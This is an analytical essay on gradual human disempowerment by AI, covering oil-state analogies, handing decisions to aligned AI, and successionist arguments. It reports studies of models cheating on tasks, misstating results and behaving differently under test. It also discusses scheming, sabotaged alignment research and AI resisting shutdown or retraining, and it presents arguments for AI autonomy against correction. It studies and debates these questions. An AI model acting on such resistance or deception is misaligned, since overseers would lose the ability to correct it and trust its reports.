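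Culture affects whether people object. Companies and states with capable AI could influence what people read, watch and discuss, which might make it harder for them to organise. People may also get out of the habit of making decisions. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which human inefficiency leads people to delegate more, so their abilities decline and they become less able to resist. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, reports that researchers already see "cognitive surrender" among AI users, especially students, who let a tool replace their own thinking. This is weak evidence about politics, since students who have a chatbot write their essays can still vote against the interests of the company that made it.

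### Oil states as a test

Some governments already have a large income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them with states that would live on taxes from AI. Most of the research concerns oil. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people demand less in return. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for a larger security force.

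*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country whose citizens have long had free healthcare and education but very little say in government. Their situation is closer to relative disempowerment than to destitution.

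The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that exported more oil were less democratic, even outside the Middle East and even when the exports were fairly small. The effect was stronger in poor countries, and exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Ross found tentative support for the ideas that governments use the revenue to reduce pressure for democracy through low taxes and patronage, and that they spend it on repression.

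Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because bad government may itself cause oil dependence by keeping other industries from growing. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2009) therefore followed individual countries over long periods. It found that when a country came to depend more on natural resources, its democracy did not tend to weaken, and transitions away from dictatorship were no less complete.

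Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that this may have been true until the 1970s but stopped being true around 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken control of oil income that previously went to foreign companies. The timing helps Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument is about what happens when money reaches the government without passing through its citizens. By 2015 there were hundreds of studies. Ross reviewed them in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) and concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He had taken part in the debate he was judging, but his conclusion is narrower than the popular idea that oil ruins democracies.

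Some countries don't fit even the narrower version. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as major oil producers and stable liberal democracies. It also cites Thad Dunning's work on Latin America, where oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) treats that fund as evidence that a capable state can turn a concentrated source of income into public wealth.

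Norway is probably a better comparison than Saudi Arabia for a rich democracy that automates its economy. The research suggests that income from outside the population, such as oil revenue, helps unaccountable rulers stay unaccountable, but it gives much less reason to expect such income to erode an established democracy. However, Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, and to pay a great deal of tax. Saudi Arabia also needs workers, many of them foreigners with few rights, which is another sign that being useful doesn't ensure good treatment. No oil state has come close to running without people, so none is evidence of what would happen to a state that did.

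### From a small share to no share

Kulveit and colleagues expect even relative disempowerment to be permanent, which is what would make it an existential catastrophe. A country that makes a terrible choice can usually choose differently later, but people who had permanently lost their influence could not, even if they lived comfortably.

Duvenaud gives a further reason to keep humans in charge. They could still decide to create some other kind of being if they came to believe that the best future belonged to it, whereas competition might lead to an irreversible future that nobody wanted. Wiblin objects that a future could be good even if no human endorsed it, for instance if conscious machines had interests of their own. Duvenaud thinks it would be a strange coincidence if events that killed or sidelined humanity also produced what humanity would have wanted. This argument wouldn't persuade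 someone who thinks value has little to do with what humans want.

A shrinking share does not by itself imply destitution. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because people need substantial resources to flourish, a global and permanent loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction. Duvenaud expects a period, perhaps a long one, in which goods are cheap and people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. He expects that land, energy or something else will eventually become scarce, and people will have to compete with machines for it. He imagines a commune of 10 to 100 people living happily on an acre of land, whom the rest of society comes to see as "criminally decadent" because the same acre could support perhaps millions of virtual beings.

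A family whose income rose more slowly than the price of land could afford less and less of it. But a family that already owned land would lose it only if it sold, faced taxes it couldn't pay, or lived under a government that no longer respected its title. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. He accepts that property rights might hold and that keeping humans alive might be very cheap.

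The authors therefore argue for the step to absolute disempowerment, but they assume that a rich and productive society would stop honouring people's claims. Their best support for this assumption is that people with almost no influence could do nothing if it happened. This shows that people would be at risk, but not how likely they would be to starve.

### What Duvenaud means by doom

In the same interview, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed and whatever drives civilisation will not produce anything valuable. People might not literally be dead. They might, for example, have been forced to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

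Most of this figure depends on a value judgement, so two people who agree completely about what will happen could still give estimates more than 60 percentage points apart. Duvenaud counts it as doom if competition replaces humanity with "relatively interesting grey goo". When Wiblin asked how the figure would change for someone who thought a future full of intelligent but unfamiliar beings was good, Duvenaud said it would drop to 5% or 10%. The remaining danger would be a single stable power that locked in the wrong values.

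The estimate also covers more than gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose influence for a while and then either fail to align a powerful AI system or suffer a much faster takeover. He gives no calculation. His number is hard to compare with Critch's 85%, which was a probability that humanity would not survive, because Duvenaud's definition of doom includes worlds with survivors.

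The idea reached a wider audience in October 2026 through the CBS News report *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. It reported that researchers think the time to prepare is now, and that one of them called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was his biggest worry. He said many people feel powerless because solving it would take a society-wide effort. Landymore's account of the report cites Kulveit through a passage from the 2025 paper, which argues that the process needs no deliberate power grab because AI's perceived usefulness is already driving it.

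### Acting while institutions still depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, agrees that there is no good proposal and finds all the known options horrible. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest starting by measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how much of it AI systems can take over.

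Those measures matter because living standards would be a poor warning sign. If Duvenaud is right, the average person would get richer while people were losing their influence. If a government waited for hardship before acting, its citizens would already have lost the means to make it act. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* similarly argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

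Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination in place before decision-makers conclude that humans have nothing left to contribute. He admits that almost nobody opposes better institutions and that progress on them is very hard. One of his projects is to train language models only on text written up to 1930 and see how well they predict the headlines of 1940. Researchers could then apply the methods that worked to a current model to predict the headlines of 2035.

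Acting early is politically difficult because governments would have to restrain a technology that was making most voters better off, and few of those voters would have noticed the decline that justified it. While the miners could still stop work, the mining town would have to bind the company to keep paying for the clinic, even though wages were good and the clinic was open.

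## The case for handing control to machines that serve human interests

Although Kulveit and colleagues (2025) treat it as a loss when people stop making the important decisions, some researchers favour handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, provided that the systems are aligned. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI "could be a grave mistake". His argument appears in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

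### What people could gain by giving up decisions

Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do much better in all three respects. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson finds that view reasonable, and compares it to not letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He also thinks handing control to AI could increase people's effective control of their situation.

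For Chin and colleagues, control means setting and reaching goals, so people can hand decisions to machines without losing it. Suppose a low-lying city has a flood barrier across its harbour, and the residents want dry houses but also want ships to get in and out. A committee of officials closes the gates too late in one storm out of 20, while software would be late in one out of 1,000. If the residents let the software decide, they get what they want more reliably. They keep control as long as they can still tell the software to take more risks for the sake of shipping, and it complies. Davidson's argument is much stronger on reaching goals than on changing them. If nobody in the city could alter the settings any more, the houses would stay dry, but the residents would have no say in how the software balanced flood risk against shipping.

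In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written as a visiting scholar at Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons to expect machines to make better decisions than people. Designers can aim to make AI virtuous, whereas evolution did not select people for virtue. AI could also become far more intelligent than people, and it could keep up when decisions come too fast for any human. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a human veto would only get in the way, like an amateur chess player's veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves.

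The chess comparison works because both players agree on what counts as winning. In the flood-prone city, an official who overrules the software may know less about tides and still be right about how much flooding the residents would accept to keep the harbour open. Bentham's Bulldog wants machines to choose goals as well as work out how to reach them, but the chess comparison gives less reason to let them choose the goals.

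### Who would lose power

Davidson thinks the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose out once states no longer need their work, but he doesn't see how the same process would remove the people at the top. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. He finds it hard to picture Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI labs competing so fiercely that they all lost power, when aligned AI could warn them of what was coming. Cooperation would also be easier to sustain because they would deal with one another repeatedly, and anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation. At worst, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems fought, and later take control of whatever their systems had won.

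Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power, even though developers have solved alignment, are one-tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who put the larger risk at 30% would therefore put the smaller one at 3%, but Davidson gives no calculation for the ratio. By contrast, Critch estimated in 2024 that people were more likely to cede the Earth gradually than to lose control of an early AGI. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Critch's gradual disaster depends on a minority who would tolerate extinction, and Davidson might count some of those cases as concentration of power.

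The guess is only that one bad outcome is less likely than two others, so it should give most people little comfort. In Bales's terms, if 50 people ruled the world through aligned machines, humanity would not be disenfranchised, but nearly everyone might be dominated. Davidson agrees that this is a serious danger, and if he is right that owners of capital would keep an income, the danger is, if anything, more likely. He objects to treating the loss of power by all humans as a separate risk of similar importance.

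### Would an honest adviser be enough?

Carl Shulman replied to Critch in 2021 that aligned advisers would warn leaders in time to prevent extinction. His argument relied on a few states having enough power to act. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These states regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

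Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the argument in 2025 while debating Kulveit online. He assumed that developers could align an AI system with a particular person, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Before the people in charge of an organisation change how it runs, they ask an AI what will happen to them.
2. If the answer is that they will lose all their power, they choose a different arrangement.
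3. They do this out of self-interest, so they don't need to reach an agreement with their rivals first.
4. If some organisations go wrong anyway, everyone else has advisers too, and can use votes or the courts against them.

A critic in the same discussion described a contest between two groups. Group A tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. Group B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The critic expected this extra condition to slow B down, so that A would win and no humans would be in charge. Greenblatt replied that B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's did while its humans kept the right to decide how to use what it gained, and that keeping those humans alive would take very few resources.

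That reply assumes alignment is solved, but Greenblatt also worked through an example where it isn't. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything, so B wins half the time. If B spends a month on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that month's work has a 50% chance of success, B has a one in six chance of winning with an AI it can trust. Greenblatt regards this as an example of misaligned AI and careless rivals, not gradual disempowerment, but it still shows how much his optimism depends on alignment being solved before the race begins.

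Kulveit questioned who would do the asking. He thinks that the people who nominally run a state or a large company mostly serve it, largely without noticing, in exchange for some of its power, money and status. Commenting on Davidson's notes, he cited Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a lot of say in the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has practically no say in it. Another reader objected that kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew this. An honest adviser might well have saved Charles I.

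Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with. He argued that if it served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed, and no human would have real power. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson replied that officeholders would foresee their loss of power and adjust the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI aligned with the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

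Even a well-meaning AI adviser might not be free to help. In Greenblatt's discussion, Kulveit jokingly imagined one that agrees its user is losing power and says that only a massive reform of government would fix this. It then declines to advise on how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching, and offers some mental health advice instead. An adviser without such limits would help people plan a coup, so governments have good reason to impose limits, but the same limits could stop it from helping people recover lost power.

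Shulman and Greenblatt have the better argument when a disaster would strike the leaders themselves within their lifetimes. A president would probably listen if an AI adviser with a good record predicted the president's death, and Kulveit does not explain why nobody in power would think to ask. His objections are stronger when the loss is slow or falls on somebody else. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the 2025 paper described a bargain in which a leader is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over. Some leaders would accept those terms even if an honest adviser explained them perfectly. A president might also welcome the news that the government no longer needed its voters.

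AI advisers also help only if leaders listen to them. Shulman argued in an interview that such advisers could have prevented huge losses during the COVID-19 pandemic, when European governments haggled over vaccine prices and lost perhaps $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. But human economists were already urging governments to spend more on vaccines in 2020. A co-author of the 2025 paper asked why leaders so often appoint and follow bad advisers today, which suggests that a shortage of good advice is only part of the problem.

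Davidson wrote the best case he could against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. The companies stop selling truthful systems, which make them look bad, and then persuade themselves that their remaining products are honest. Eventually even the owners have nobody to warn them. Rival countries cannot reassure each other either, because letting a foreign AI inspect their own would expose their secrets. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still fairly unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful where people can check, and he expects that honesty to carry over to questions they cannot check.

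### Can a system stay half aligned?

Much of this disagreement concerns AI that doesn't try to seize power but doesn't fully serve its users either. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a danger in that case, since severe misalignment would lead to an ordinary AI takeover and very good alignment would prevent the problem. He doubts this middle state would last. During the years it took people to lose their influence, companies could put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems aligned enough to do this work properly would produce better-aligned successors, which would do it better still, while less aligned systems would make little progress.

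For example, suppose AI systems go against their users' wishes in 8% of decisions. After three generations, the rate would fall to 1% if each generation halved it for its successor, or rise to 64% if each doubled it. It would stay at 8% only if improvements and new faults happened to balance.

Davidson sees two ways the research could fail. The AI systems might be secretly sabotaging it, which is the familiar danger of machines that seek power. Or they might do whatever earns them a reward, without caring whether the research succeeds and without hiding what they are doing. In this second case, he thinks people would probably notice, and might then either fix the problem or accidentally create a system that did seek power. He allows that partial alignment might also persist in this case.

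The balance could also be less of a coincidence than it looks. Davidson suggests that alignment may get harder as systems become more intelligent and their work more complex, so that each improvement would only keep pace. Companies might also choose to stop improving alignment. A co-author of the 2025 paper told Davidson that his main worry was a severe trade-off between safety and performance, in which developers know how to align a system but sell a less aligned one because it performs better. Competition would then hold the failure rate near the level customers tolerate, much as it led Critch's boards to cancel their check-ins. Davidson's claim is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what researchers could build than of what companies would use.

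### The wrong handoff and the right one

Davidson leaves open what an aligned AI should do when people's values are mistaken. A personal guest post by Bentham's Bulldog, published in Forethought's newsletter in June 2026, is largely about this question. It describes two kinds of handoff that would go wrong. In one, profit-maximising AI with no moral aims takes control of most of the world's resources. In the other, people hand control to AI that permanently locks in the moral beliefs of the 21st century, which Bentham's Bulldog compares to ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society.

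The essay contrasts mirroring AI, which adopts human values, perhaps removing some inconsistencies, with reflective AI, which reasons about values for itself and may reach conclusions its makers reject. In deciding what to do with a forest, a mirroring AI would weigh timber, hikers and rare species much as people do now. A reflective AI might conclude that the suffering of the forest's wild animals mattered far more, though most people have never thought about it. Bentham's Bulldog prefers reflective AI because every past society seems to have made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first not to.

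The case depends heavily on how much better the future could be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of a world run on the correct one, and that a world not guided by moral aims would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, or less than 1% of the value of the best world. If there are no moral facts to discover, the AI would act like a parliament representing the views people would hold after careful reflection. In the essay's example, half the seats go to people who want the greatest total welfare, 30% to people who see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% to people who think an extra life improves the world only if it is good enough. People could also agree that humans will control the solar system and AI will decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

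Before such a handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would look for six things:

- People have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming, either from its behaviour when it had the chance to do harm or from studying its inner workings.
- It is good at philosophy, in the judgement of professional philosophers, and sometimes holds moral views that people do not.
- It remains willing to revise its values.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
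- It is vastly more intelligent than people before it takes over most decisions.
- It has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and has spent a period advising humans on the biggest decisions.

These conditions make checking harder, because an AI that must sometimes disagree with people about right and wrong may look just like a misaligned one. If the reflective AI proposed something horrifying for the forest, people would have to decide whether it was wise or misaligned. Bentham's Bulldog would first establish that the AI was excellent at philosophy and then ask it whether its conclusions were objectively true. But philosophers disagree about these questions, so their approval would be weak evidence in the cases that matter. A mirroring AI is easier to check, because people can at least say whether it understood their wishes, but it would repeat mistakes they don't know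 they are making.

It is also unclear whether a reflective AI would still serve human interests. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they eventually make nearly all decisions. People might have good moral reasons to accept that, but it goes well beyond Davidson's claim that machines could help people get what they want.

### How anyone could tell

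Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should hand off power until they are sure they have solved alignment, and expects people to find out whether they have fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. In 500 years, Bentham's Bulldog writes, people will either know or be dead. But survival would not rule out a system that kept people comfortable while spending 99% of the economy's resources on its own aims. Davidson's argument against his own position ends with roughly this scenario.

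Testing provides only limited assurance, even against a simple failure. If the flood barrier's software handled 30 storms without a mistake, the city could be 95% confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 10% of storms. To be equally confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 storms, the city would need about 3,000 without a mistake. It could simulate those storms, but the results would be reliable only if the software behaved the same way in a simulation as in a real storm.

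Today's AI systems often behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The better behavior in real use is good news, but people deciding whether to hand over an army need to know how a system will behave in real use, and they could not have learned that from these tests.

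A small experiment found that a test can also make a model look better behaved than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. In some other runs, the model misstated the numbers its own code used, although anyone could have checked them. This is slight evidence against Davidson's hope that AI will at least be truthful where people can check.

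People can also watch a system while it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It also says that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) points out that AI may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. If so, people could have less justification for trusting machines even as the machines become more trustworthy.

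Outside checks are just beginning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week trial in which the research group's staff would work at OpenAI and assess its internal alignment tests. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it cannot claim progress on alignment without being able to measure it, and explains where each of its methods falls short.

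Better methods may well come, and people relying on an adviser could start by scoring its forecasts for the next month or year. But the most important warning for the adviser argument might be about what a government will look like in 30 years. A good record on short-term forecasts would make that warning more credible, though the adviser might still be honest only about things people would soon find out.

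### Stopping misalignment and power grabs, not delegation

Davidson would let AI replace people once there was strong evidence of what he calls deep alignment. Until then, he would want a human to ultimately own any company that AI ran. He would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem began to appear.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over more control as the evidence improved, and would keep a legal procedure for humans to take it back if the handoff came too early. The essay suggests preventing a power grab through a single international project, or through a rule that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind must agree on a plan before a government follows it. Human and AI investigators would look for collusion. Agreement among the models would be less reassuring if similar training had given them all the same fault.

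On this view, a government may automate its ministries, and even its army, if two conditions are met. Someone must have verified the aims of any software that makes high-stakes decisions, and no small group may secretly make that software serve its own interests. The evidence from OpenAI and AISI suggests that a full handoff today would not meet the first condition. The flood-prone city could still let well-tested software run its barrier. The residents should take back control of the gates if the software starts misreporting the water level, or if they learn that the mayor has set it to keep one district dry at the expense of the others.

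## The case for accepting machines as successors

Davidson would give high-stakes decisions only to machines that served human interests, whereas successionists would accept machines with aims of their own. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox's definition of successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres dislikes the term because it leaves out people who also want posthumans to replace our species but hope to become those posthumans themselves. Most arguments for succession do not require extinction, though, and the most careful one is only that people should accept losing power while they stay alive and well off.

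### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, made this case in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025). It comes to roughly five steps:

1. As economies grow, groups that once dominated them often lose relative wealth and influence.
2. This need not make them worse off, because growth can add new wealth without taking theirs.
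3. Advanced AI agents will probably have the kind of mind that entitles people to freedom, and what a mind is made of should not matter.
4. People let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful, even though the children will have goals of their own. AI agents with such minds deserve the same chance.
5. So a peaceful transfer of power from humans to AI is not bad in itself.

Barnett uses "peaceful" to describe a transition in which humans keep their rights and property while their share of wealth, prestige and decisions falls, perhaps to a very low level. He would not call a transition peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until people died, or stole humanity's wealth.

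In another discussion, Barnett complained that writers use "disempowerment" for two different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and are treated well by AIs. In the other, humans are permanently poor and oppressed. He considers the first acceptable and roughly what he expects, and the second much worse and less likely. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and humans received 1% of it, they would have ten times today's total income. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider this outcome an enormous loss, so they and Barnett could disagree about whether to prevent it even if they accepted all the same figures.

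Barnett also asks readers to imagine parents who have children genetically engineered to serve them. The law protects these children from abuse but gives them no freedom. If a child develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents may replace it or rewrite its preferences. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks much AI alignment work proposes treating machines the same way.

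One possible reply is that an AI designed to enjoy serving people would have no other wishes to suppress. This design especially worries Schwitzgebel and Garza. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, they object to building an AI with human-level moral standing that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators, and they want such a system to be free to explore other values. They also argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why, and being made of silicon does not seem to be one.

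The philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that more control over AI is always better. In *A New Control Problem?* (2022), he notes that people admire self-control but think it wrong for one person to control another completely. Wanting complete control over a robot is more troubling the more it resembles a person, at least because of what that control would symbolise. But if an AI worked more like an extension of its user's mind, controlling it might resemble self-control.

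Humans could accept Nyholm's argument without sharing power with machines, by declining to build machines that it would be wrong to control. A government could, for example, allow route planners and ban humanlike agents. Barnett's case is therefore a stronger reason to accept such agents once they exist than to create them. He expects them to appear anyway, because developers might make mistakes in alignment or deliberately create independent AIs, much as people have children. An AI built to serve a billionaire might also outlive that person, keep pursuing what it took to be the billionaire's wishes, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

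### What happened to the aristocrats

Barnett's main historical example comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In most societies before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class controlled politics and held almost all the capital. Over the next 100 to 200 years, that class lost most or all of its influence. Millidge suggested that humans could become an aristocracy living off the work of AIs, and expected humans to lose their position in much the same way.

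Barnett accepts the comparison between humans and landed aristocrats during industrialisation, and finds it reassuring. Many landowners invested in industry and did well. Others ignored it and still lived comfortably, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. He acknowledges that violence occasionally broke out against aristocrats. Blocking industrialisation might have preserved their dominance for a few more decades, but it would have held back everybody else. Barnett thinks humans could likewise invest in the AI economy, or even join it by uploading their minds to computers.

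Duvenaud, as he told Wiblin, finds the same history alarming, because he believes the aristocrats mostly missed out on the new wealth.

British history gives some support to both Barnett's account and Duvenaud's. For much of the nineteenth century, landowners with coal under their estates or fields beside a growing town collected large sums from industry. Barnett's account fits this period better. Duvenaud's better fits what followed. From the 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down farm rents, death duties rose from 1894, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. Most of the British families who had to sell their estates still lived in ordinary comfort, whereas in Russia revolutionaries took the aristocrats' land and killed many of them.

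The comparison is weakest on why the British aristocrats were safe. They lost power to other people, who also needed food, clean air and protection from thieves. An earl who lost everything could rely on laws that shopkeepers wanted for themselves, and his children could become shopkeepers. AIs might write laws that served AIs well but did nothing to keep the air breathable, and people could not easily become AIs unless mind uploading worked.

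One reader of Barnett's essay doubted that AIs would become rich. The reader argued that the people who overtook the aristocrats did so by earning wages, but AIs are easy to copy, so competition among them should push their pay down to the cost of running them. Humans, meanwhile, start out owning everything. Barnett answered that freed slaves had gained some independence through paid work without any starting capital. He also thought that AIs might at first earn more than they needed, because labour is scarce today compared with capital. If GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, could own itself and charge $20 a month, it could pay for its own hosting and perhaps have something left over. But if anyone could run another copy, somebody would soon offer the same service for $19. If the reader is right, humans would keep more of their power than Barnett expects, and AIs could gain much of it only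 with legal help or through crime.

### Hanson on descendants and law

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks machines with different values pose a problem that people have always faced with their own children. His 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* takes a warning that machines might destroy what humans value and replaces "machines" with "descendants". The warning still makes sense because it applies to any successors with more power and different values, and parents have long tried to pass their values on to their children.

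In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that AIs are literally humanity's descendants. He defines genes as whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their offspring, and says most human genes in this sense are now in culture. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. Hanson compares people who would stop this to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case the leavers' descendants became stronger than those who stayed. In his view, the total alignment some people demand would amount to permanent enslavement or mind control.

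Hanson's argument depends heavily on his wide definition of a gene. Under that definition, a company would be a descendant of its founder, though few founders would give up their children's future for the company's. He also argues that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, however strange they are. Natural selection may explain why people care about their children, but it gives them no reason to care about whatever else evolution would favour.

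Hanson's argument about law does not depend on treating AIs as children. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he describes asking his students what sort of robots they wanted. Most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones, while a group of AI experts mostly wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thinks both answers miss what matters. He asks what someone would look for in a country to retire to. Few people would choose one by surveying its citizens' values. They would want to know some people there, buy good things cheaply, and not have to fear robbery or murder.

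While robots remain roughly as capable as people, Hanson would want skilled, law-abiding robots to trade with. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans would be like retirees, with little to offer except what they already own. He thinks humans could still live comfortably if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live with strangers who look and act differently, as long as the strangers are similar enough to use these methods too.

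Retirees can choose among many countries and leave if the law gets worse, but humanity would have nowhere else to go. In a more recent interview, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson told Daniel Faggella that civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and that something more adaptive will probably replace the present order. If he is right, refusing to build machine successors would not keep people with today's values in control of the future.

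### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards for its actions. He explained why he considers succession inevitable to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025):

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
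3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton wants humanity to be proud of its successors, whether they are AIs or people enhanced by technology. He describes four stages of the universe, in which dust forms stars, stars give rise to planets, planets to life, and life to designed beings. Parents can produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who did understand it could change it deliberately, and the AIs they built could design others.

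Patel accepted the four steps but pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand them the future. He argued that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have asked what kind of change was coming before supporting a revolution. He suggested teaching AIs to be honest and refuse harmful requests, much as parents teach their children. Sutton asked whether any values were universal. He said that most people have little influence over world affairs, that the present situation is "pretty bad", and that it would be aggressive to insist on one's own vision of the future. But he agreed that change should be voluntary.

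That condition is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable, because people who refuse something inevitable cannot prevent it. The first step is also weaker than it seems, since countries without a world government banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Humanity's power over other animals supports the fourth step, but there are many exceptions. The cleverest people, for example, rarely run countries. Even a sound argument that machines will take over would not show that people should welcome them.

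In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton still called AI the inevitable next step for the universe and said people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also warned against centralised control based on fear. In July he left Keen Technologies, where he had worked with the programmer John Carmack, to start his own AI lab, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). At a 2023 conference, he said that self-driving cars should not have unrestricted autonomy, but that some other AIs might be more like citizens than tools, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

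### Giving AIs something to lose

Barnett expects AIs with legal freedoms to be safer, because they could pursue their goals without fighting humans. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein developed this idea using game theory. If a company learns that its AI has goals the company doesn't share, it has good reason to shut the AI down or retrain it, so an AI that expects this has good reason to disable the humans first.

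Suppose each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

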